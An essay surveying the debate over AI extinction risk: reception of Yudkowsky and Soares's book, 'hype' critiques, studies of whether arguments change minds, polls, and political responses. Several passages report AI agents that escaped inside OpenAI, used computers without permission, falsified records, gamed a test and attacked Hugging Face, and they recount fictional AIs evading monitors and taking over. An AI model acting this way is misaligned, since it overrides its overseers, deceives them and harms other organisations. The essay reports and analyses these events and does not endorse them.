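Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI researchers who are optimistic about alignment to alchemists with grand theories about turning lead into gold. In *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a LessWrong writer objects that AI safety work doesn't look like alchemy's consistent failures. Collier adds that real alchemists wrote painstaking laboratory notes. She judges the book as a proof and advises readers who want MIRI's actual argument to go back to Yudkowsky's old blog posts. Alexander judges it as an introduction and would happily give it to a newcomer.

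### The book after a year

On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) reviewed the year since its publication in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They point to coding agents that do hours of a programmer's work, to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, which they rate as equal to a nation state's, and above all to the agents that got loose inside OpenAI and then attacked other companies. They borrow podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of these agents as a succession of secret AI "civilizations".

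That description is disputed. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) relays a complaint from Anil Seth, who studies consciousness. Seth agrees that the agents did unexpectedly bad things and that companies need much better testing and containment, but he thinks Patel's language badly misleads readers. The wording affects how well the book seems to have aged, because "civilisation" suggests lasting common purposes, whereas METR's investigators found agents that were mostly trying to pass a test.

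Even when described in plainer language, the incident resembles parts of Sable's story that reviewers had found far-fetched. Copies of a model found one another, used computers without permission and falsified records, while the company missed warning signs for weeks. Kraus's doubt that a developer would be as careless as DeepAI now looks less justified. But the July agents wrote their plans in readable English, and people noticed and stopped them, whereas in the book nobody suspects an AI even after Sable releases a plague.

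### Sable and the Riemann hypothesis

When the story begins, Sable has just finished training and can solve the Riemann hypothesis. In September 2025 that was a quick way to tell readers that Sable was far beyond any existing AI. Fourteen months later, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

The proof supports the book's assumption that AI would not stop at the level of human mathematicians, and it makes Sable's starting point much less far-fetched. Yudkowsky and Soares gave no date and did not predict which problem would be solved first, so the proof does not confirm a forecast. It also differs from Sable's case because Alpöge was working with Claude, while Sable needs no mathematician's help.

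The proof provides almost no evidence about an AI's goals. People who expect AI to stay under control could also expect it to become brilliant at mathematics, so the result fits their view as well as the book's. The fact that an AI helped to prove the hypothesis without anyone dying does not count against the book either, because the book's thesis is about superintelligence. Even in its story, the public notices nothing wrong for some time after Sable's mathematical test.

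Sable is also good at everything else it needs, including hacking, biology, persuasion and keeping secrets. Real models have developed unevenly, and a computer can check a proof far more easily than anyone can rehearse taking over a company. Sable's escape depends most on its ability to reason in ways its monitors can't follow, and a model can prove a famous theorem without being able to do that.

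## The charge that talk of extinction is hype or a distraction

Some critics object to the effects of talking about extinction, or to the motives of the people who do it, rather than to the four premises. They often treat three separate claims as one: that such talk draws attention away from harms AI already causes, that it advertises AI companies' products by making the technology sound impressive, and that it helps large companies obtain rules that shut out smaller rivals.

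None of these claims directly affects whether the argument is sound. A company that sells burglar alarms profits from fear of burglars, but burglars still exist. Motives matter more to people who rely on insiders' word instead of examining the premises, because a warning is weaker evidence if the speaker would have given it whether or not the danger was real.

### What the critics argue

The best-known version of this charge is in *The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. They open with a forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, asked the guests for their P(doom). The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call the language of P(doom) "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios". They contrast these scenarios with the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters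 after face-recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence to a picture of a thief. The same police force held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours after another false match.

Bender and Hanna also regard "AI" as a marketing term. It covers software that approves loans, recognises faces, recommends films, translates speech or generates text. They think the shared name makes each of these look cleverer than it is. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, a September reading list for anxious readers, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) quote the book's description of AI's doomsayers and promoters as "two sides of the same coin". They say both groups believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable.

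Eye magazine quotes another of their complaints, that people who cared about humanity's future would be working to cut carbon emissions, not racing to build models that use ever more energy. This is a fair criticism of company heads who warn about AI while building it, but it doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want AI development to stop.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more selective in *AI Snake Oil* (2024), which they wrote before "AI as Normal Technology". They compare debates about "AI" to an argument over whether vehicles harm the environment among people who have only the word "vehicle" for bicycles, lorries and spacecraft. They mainly criticise software meant to predict what will happen to individuals. In one test they discuss, 160 teams used thousands of facts about each of some 4,000 families to try to predict outcomes such as children's school grades. The best entries did barely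 better than a simple formula that used four facts. They think generative AI, which produces text and images, is useful but oversold. On extinction, they would rather defend against specific dangers such as hacking and engineered viruses than try to stop anyone from building powerful AI.

Gary Marcus accepts much more of the danger. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development but not the one-sentence statement on extinction, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). He still holds both positions. In October 2026 he warned on television that AI would cost lives and that letting companies police themselves was not enough, according to Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026). But a month earlier he had told viewers not to worry about extinction by 2030, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI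 is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He presumes that superintelligence will come eventually, but objects that nobody has explained with any sophistication how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting power to killing everyone. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares made the best attempt, but found that part of their book weak and unconvincing.

This is an objection to the fourth premise, and it is reasonable against a forecast of extinction within four years. It is weaker against Carlsmith's version of the argument, in which humanity could survive but permanently lose control of its future.

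In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball objects mostly to how people discuss the subject. He complains that journalists never asked how Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had arrived at a risk above 10%. He wants urgent laws against fraud, deepfakes and AI-generated child pornography. He also thinks the phrase "gone rogue" shifts responsibility from OpenAI to its software. He cites Melanie Mitchell's point that the company had turned off safeguards before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Ball is right that OpenAI is responsible, though poor security only partly explains what happened.

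A month later, Ball went further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* and blamed the AI industry for setting the terms of the debate. This is historically doubtful, because Turing, Good, Omohundro and Bostrom had set out the main ideas before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, though the industry may have made those ideas famous.

### How reviewers received the two books

*The AI Con* won praise mainly for its account of present harms. Bender and Hanna selected the favourable lines from *Science*, *Nature* and other publications that appear on the book's website. But the *New Scientist* reviewer hints at a reservation, saying that many of their arguments about harm hold even for readers who think AI is more capable than Bender and Hanna allow. A sympathetic reviewer on Scroll.in agrees that enthusiasts and doomsayers share a nearly religious faith in the technology, which leaves companies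 in control of its development.

Jerry Lawson's *Book Review*, on the legal research site LLRX, credits Bender and Hanna with identifying real problems, including data centres' energy use and the loss of in-person mentoring. But Lawson wanted an objective study of AI's potential and pitfalls, and thought the book fell short. A hostile blog post, *"The AI Con" Con*, objects that the book's account of AI's abilities would have been accurate in 2020, and that Bender and Hanna admit they don't use the technology.

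The complaint about capabilities has grown stronger since the book went to press in late 2024, because AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. That makes it harder to dismiss the first premise as salesmanship. It doesn't weaken the book's examples of wrongful arrests, which happened because the software was bad and the police trusted it.

*AI Snake Oil* was less exposed to this problem because Narayanan and Kapoor had separated the kinds of AI that work from those that don't. Better language models do not refute their case against using AI to predict people's lives, which may be hard to predict because so much depends on chance. *Nature* included the book among its ten best of 2024.

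### Whether it draws attention from present harms

*Nature* had made the distraction claim itself in a 2023 editorial, which urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asked in reply why people shouldn't care about both. That is a good answer if attention can grow, but space on a newspaper's front page and time in a legislature are limited. Researchers can test whether one worry displaces another.

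Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each treatment group saw five headlines with short introductions, all about either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

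Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The distraction claim predicts that they would also lower people's ratings of immediate harms. Compared with the control group, those ratings changed as follows:

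| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A small number in the last column means chance is an unlikely explanation, after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of the tests would pass the usual 5% standard by luck.

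Only one change in the table clearly meets the standard, and it is an increase in concern. The only fall narrowly misses it, and the larger third study did not reproduce that fall. The third study's result for impact is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The experiments therefore don't consistently support the distraction claim, though they can't rule out a small effect. People in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

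However, five headlines in one sitting are a weak substitute for years of news coverage. People can also rate any number of dangers as serious, while governments and charities have to divide up money and staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

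The evidence about institutions consists mostly of examples. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Schumer's forum on doom was the eighth in a series, and earlier ones had covered jobs, elections and privacy. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but anyone can check these examples.

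They show that governments did not ignore present harms, but not what governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are likely. For instance, removing biased material from training data may do little to prevent an AI takeover.

### Whether it sells AI

Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) makes the bluntest claim that extinction warnings are advertising. Seymour argues that when insiders warn that their products could wipe out humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

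Alexander answered such charges in October 2026. He argues that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside, and cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey, in which most respondents were academics. Hinton quit Google to warn people. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, the only one of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

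Alexander also shows that some company leaders were worried long before they had products to sell. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, debated the danger with Yudkowsky and others in 2013, and the transcript runs to 62 pages. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he hired an adviser who proposed that AI companies form a coalition to avoid an arms race.

This is strong evidence that many of the people giving warnings believe them. Ball and Marcus already accept that they do. Bender and Hanna allow that some people selling AI believe their own marketing, but say what matters is that they can sell AI that way. Showing that the warnings are sincere therefore rebuts the charge of a plot, but not the charge that they are good for business.

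Marcus makes that second charge. He thinks a decade of talk about doom has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, and that investors have added billions after every new alarm. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence of this. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth and also increased fear of AI. They add that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products. Frightening the public is a risky way to sell something because it invites regulation.

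The companies' origins support Marcus's view better. Musk recommended *Superintelligence* and then helped found OpenAI, and Amodei worried about AI for years before he co-founded Anthropic. Fear of AI seems to have led some capable people to build it, hoping to do so more safely than others would. Alexander's evidence that Amodei's concern was genuine fits this account as well as it fits Alexander's own.

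### Whether it helps large companies shut out rivals

Alexander thinks the most popular theory is regulatory capture, in which a few well-connected companies persuade the government that nobody else can be trusted with AI. The idea is plausible in general because the cost of following a rule often depends little on a company's size. If safety tests cost $10 million a year, they take up 0.1% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue and 20% at one with $50 million. But a rule that applies only to the largest models, like the bill California's governor vetoed, puts the burden on the largest developers.

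Whether safety rules favor the leading AI companies depends on the particular rule. In September 2026 Amodei called for outside evaluators to have lasting access to the leading companies' models, and for those companies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called these proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was slowing down. An agreement that limited only the leaders' progress could help smaller companies catch up, while limits that applied to every company could protect the leaders' position.

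Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is already making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. This could happen unintentionally, for example if governments allowed only companies with very secure data centres to train powerful models. It would be a real drawback of such a policy, but people who think extinction is likely might still accept it.

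### Who is behind the opposite campaign

Industry money also supports people who dismiss the danger. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools to collect over 10,000 tweets attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common in September 2026, immediately after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

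Johnston traces much of this activity to an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the AI industry and the White House. The group includes the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups that oppose regulation, some of which the firm funds. He concludes that the charge of running a messaging campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He also admits that well-funded groups promote warnings about AI, and that some of the busiest critics have no known ties to the industry.

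He searched for particular attacks and the accounts that made them, so his figures can't show what share of all scepticism comes from people with a stake in AI. The sudden increase doesn't prove coordination, because everyone was reacting to the same news. Still, his findings make it hard to argue that the industry as a whole wants people to fear extinction, since part of it is paying to persuade them not to. But that spending doesn't show that the sceptics are wrong. Whether Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking are justified, for example, depends on his reasoning and not on who benefits from them.

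## Whether popular accounts change minds

Warnings about AI now reach millions of people, but it is hard to tell how many they have persuaded. A poll taken after a book comes out shows what people believe but not why. To measure a text's effect, researchers have to ask for people's views before and after they read it, and preferably compare them with similar people who read something else. Most studies of this kind have tested short readings or talks, not whole books.

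### What AI researchers liked reading

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, gave eight introductions to AI safety to about 28 researchers, whom they had picked at random from the authors of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The combined ranking, from best to worst, was:

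1. Jacob Steinhardt's blog posts on how AI changes as it gets bigger
2. Vael Gates's talk on what AI researchers think about the risks
3. Sam Bowman's case for language researchers to take an interest in safety
4. John Schulman's answers to common arguments about alignment
5. Stuart Russell's short essay "Of Myths and Moonshine"
6. Paul Christiano's talk on alignment research
7. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard
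8. Joseph Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI

The researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field. They complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and the emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence. Gates and Burns noticed that the three lowest-ranked items were favourites among effective altruists, so people who already worry about AI may be poor judges of what their colleagues will like.

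Several readers commented on Gates and Burns's study that liking a text is different from being persuaded by it. Steinhardt's posts barely mention existential risk, and one reader remarked that an article on some other subject could have come first. Gates helped to run the study and wrote the item that came second. With so few people, the order of neighbouring items means little, and chance could easily produce the gap between Steinhardt's average of 5.7 and Gates's 5.4 on the seven-point scale for liking.

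Field tested whether reading could change experts' minds by giving each participant one of four texts, including Russell's essay, an emotional forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people completed this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The result makes a large effect unlikely, at least from a few minutes' reading.

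### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking to one another. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, report each group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

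| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. Outside events contributed to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4.

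Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. Both groups also gave AI roughly a 90% chance of outperforming people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. But the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans had often wiped out less intelligent species. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

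The gap also came partly from dates and definitions. In this project, "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or an almost total collapse of population or the economy, which leaves out futures where people live comfortably but have lost control. When the question covered a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%.

The participants looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views, although theory had not. The attack on Hugging Face is at least close to such a demonstration, so asking the same 22 people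 again would show whether the sceptics' views have changed.

### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

The two most famous converts also say they were persuaded by what AI could do. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said he no longer believed that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. The best language models had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain but knew far more than any one person, which suggested to him that they might have a better way of learning. He had also been trying to design computers that worked more like brains, and came to see a great advantage in digital ones. Thousands of identical copies can each learn something different and then share it by combining the changes to their weights, which is much faster than people sharing what they know by talking.

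Bengio says he changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. He had not expected machines to master language so soon, and he has said that thinking about his children and grandson made the danger feel real. He had already known the argument for years. In 2019 he endorsed Russell's *Human Compatible* and joined the Facebook discussion in which Russell presented the coffee robot example to LeCun.

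Neither man says a book changed his mind, and in Bengio's case a book he admired was not enough to do so. But books may have helped indirectly. Bengio already knew why a machine that learned as fast as ChatGPT might be dangerous, while someone new to the argument might have seen just a clever product. People's accounts of why they changed their minds are also not always reliable, and the experience of two eminent scientists is a poor guide to how other people respond.

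### Short arguments and the public

Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested short written arguments on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and then made the estimate again. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that in the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them, and the rest left them unchanged. The average increase was about 1.3 percentage points.

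That effect is close to zero. If the 175 or so people who changed their estimates had each chosen a direction by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Readers found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, though it was among the least effective at raising their estimates.

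In an earlier round, Grace and Young had listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, often after saying that they found the argument fairly compelling, and seven raised them. The sample was tiny, but the result suggests that experiments presenting only one side may not show how a popular book affects its readers, who will eventually meet the counterarguments too.

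The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners use it often. One reader suggested that the experts may have sounded reassuring, because the text gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, while the median participant had started at 11%.

In experiments with headlines and proper control groups, Hoes and Gilardi found a small but clearer effect on how capable people thought AI was of causing catastrophe. A few paragraphs can apparently make the danger seem a little more plausible, but a book takes several hours to read, so its effect may differ.

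### A talk about the 2025 book

The closest thing to a test of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed the book for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers 89 audience members gave before and after the event.

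Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. This exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one of them. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people went up, six went down and 54 gave the same answer as before. The effect depended heavily on how much people already knew:

| Knew the subject | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change (points) |
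|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderately | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| As an expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The last row represents only two people who changed their answers, so it is no evidence that experts recognized flaws in the argument. In the other rows, newcomers changed their views a good deal, while people who had already formed a view mostly kept it, which fits the rest of the evidence.

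The study had no control group, however, and its two authors were the speaker and the moderator. After an hour-long talk about extinction, people who see the same question again can guess which answer the speaker hopes for. The audience had chosen to come to an event with an alarming title, and nobody asked them again a month later. The study shows that a talk can raise people's estimates for an evening, but it is unknown whether the change lasts or also happens to people reading alone.

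### AI 2027, the book and the polls

Unlike the books, *AI 2027* tells its story month by month. A fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds systems it can no longer understand. Readers can choose between two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, it slows down, goes back to models whose reasoning people can read, and stays in control. Much of the argument about the scenario has been over its dates, which Pinker mocked.

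The share of Americans who worry that AI will end the human race rose in the months after March 2025, according to YouGov. The scenario *AI 2027* came out at the beginning of April, but it may not explain the rise. Companies released several new models in the same period, and there is no sign that most of the people polled had heard of the scenario.

YouGov had already found 46% of Americans concerned about AI causing human extinction in 2023, two years before the scenario or the book. Even that figure is hard to interpret. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, calls the question ambiguous. People asked "How concerned are you about the possibility" may be expected to take into account how likely they think extinction is, or only to say how much the idea of it bothers them.

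Public support for regulation to prevent superintelligent AI also predates Yudkowsky and Soares's book. PC Gamer's earlier article *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reported that only 16% opposed such regulation. The book can't have created that majority, though it may have made some of those people care more.

Voters are more likely to believe that AI will end humanity than to treat it as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from the end of May and start of June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25% held the first view without naming AI, only about 2% did both. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expect extinction, only slightly more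 than the share of other voters who named AI.

People who really expected AI to kill them would presumably rank the subject higher, so many of these answers may express unease more than settled belief. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest other reasons for the low ranking: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find nothing in extinction to connect with their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, conclude that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action.

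### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that he accused both companies, in a series of posts on X, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he left two months before his stock options would have vested. This made it harder to accuse him of having a financial motive.

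Coxon's warning about AI probably spread faster than most. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put its audience at 100 million within two days, and by 13 September the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views. However, a view doesn't necessarily mean that someone read the warning, and one person can account for many views. Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Paddo quotes Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

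About two weeks later, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 American adults. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8% said it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

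These figures show that concern was widespread after Coxon resigned, but not that he caused it. That would take the same question asked shortly beforehand, and a sizeable difference between the answers. The poll has a margin of error of 2.9 points. If an earlier one had the same margin, the difference between them would have a margin of

√(2.9² + 2.9²) ≈ 4.1

so any change smaller than about four points could be chance.

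Our World in Data notes that comparable opinion data on AI over long periods are rare, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans the same core questions in February and March 2026 and again in June and July (*AI W38 Topline*, 2026). A third round would show how opinion had moved since, but it couldn't separate the effect of Coxon's resignation from the effects of the Hugging Face attack, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra or the company heads who were by then calling for a slowdown themselves.

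Some evidence suggests that incidents persuade people who are unmoved by warnings. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservatives and liberals in the summer of 2026, in which participants rated a message as they heard it. In July the message relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced these with the story of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had not heard about. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and describes many participants as horrified.

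The August groups were a separate round, and Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, for instance by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, so this was not an experiment. But the result is consistent with what the sceptical forecasters said would change their minds, and with Hinton's and Bengio's accounts.

### Books, scenarios and politicians

A popular account can also matter by reaching a few powerful people. US Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*. When the interviewer asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause either. The scenario's race with China seems to have weighed on him at least as much as its misaligned AI. President Trump has since opposed slowing down for the same reason.

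In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems that show certain warning signs, and would pause the development of advanced AI. Congress has not passed it. The bill's aim is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's, and their book had made a ban easier to discuss in public a year earlier. But the bill also came two months after the Hugging Face attack and in the same month as Coxon's resignation. Any of these could have encouraged its sponsors, and the order of events does not show which did.

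Voters' support for a ban on more powerful AI systems depends on the alternatives. In the Future of Life Institute's poll *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, but preferred a temporary ban to no rules at all by 63% to 17%. Both organisations want stricter rules, and the wording of their questions may have increased support for them. Still, the second poll is evidence against reading the first as a mandate for a ban.

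Engagious found that people in its first round supported safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Politicians can therefore win votes for testing AI systems, or for requiring companies to report incidents, without persuading anyone that humanity might die out. A worldwide halt lasting decades is much harder to ask for, and voters seem unlikely to accept the sacrifices unless many more of them come to believe the argument behind it.
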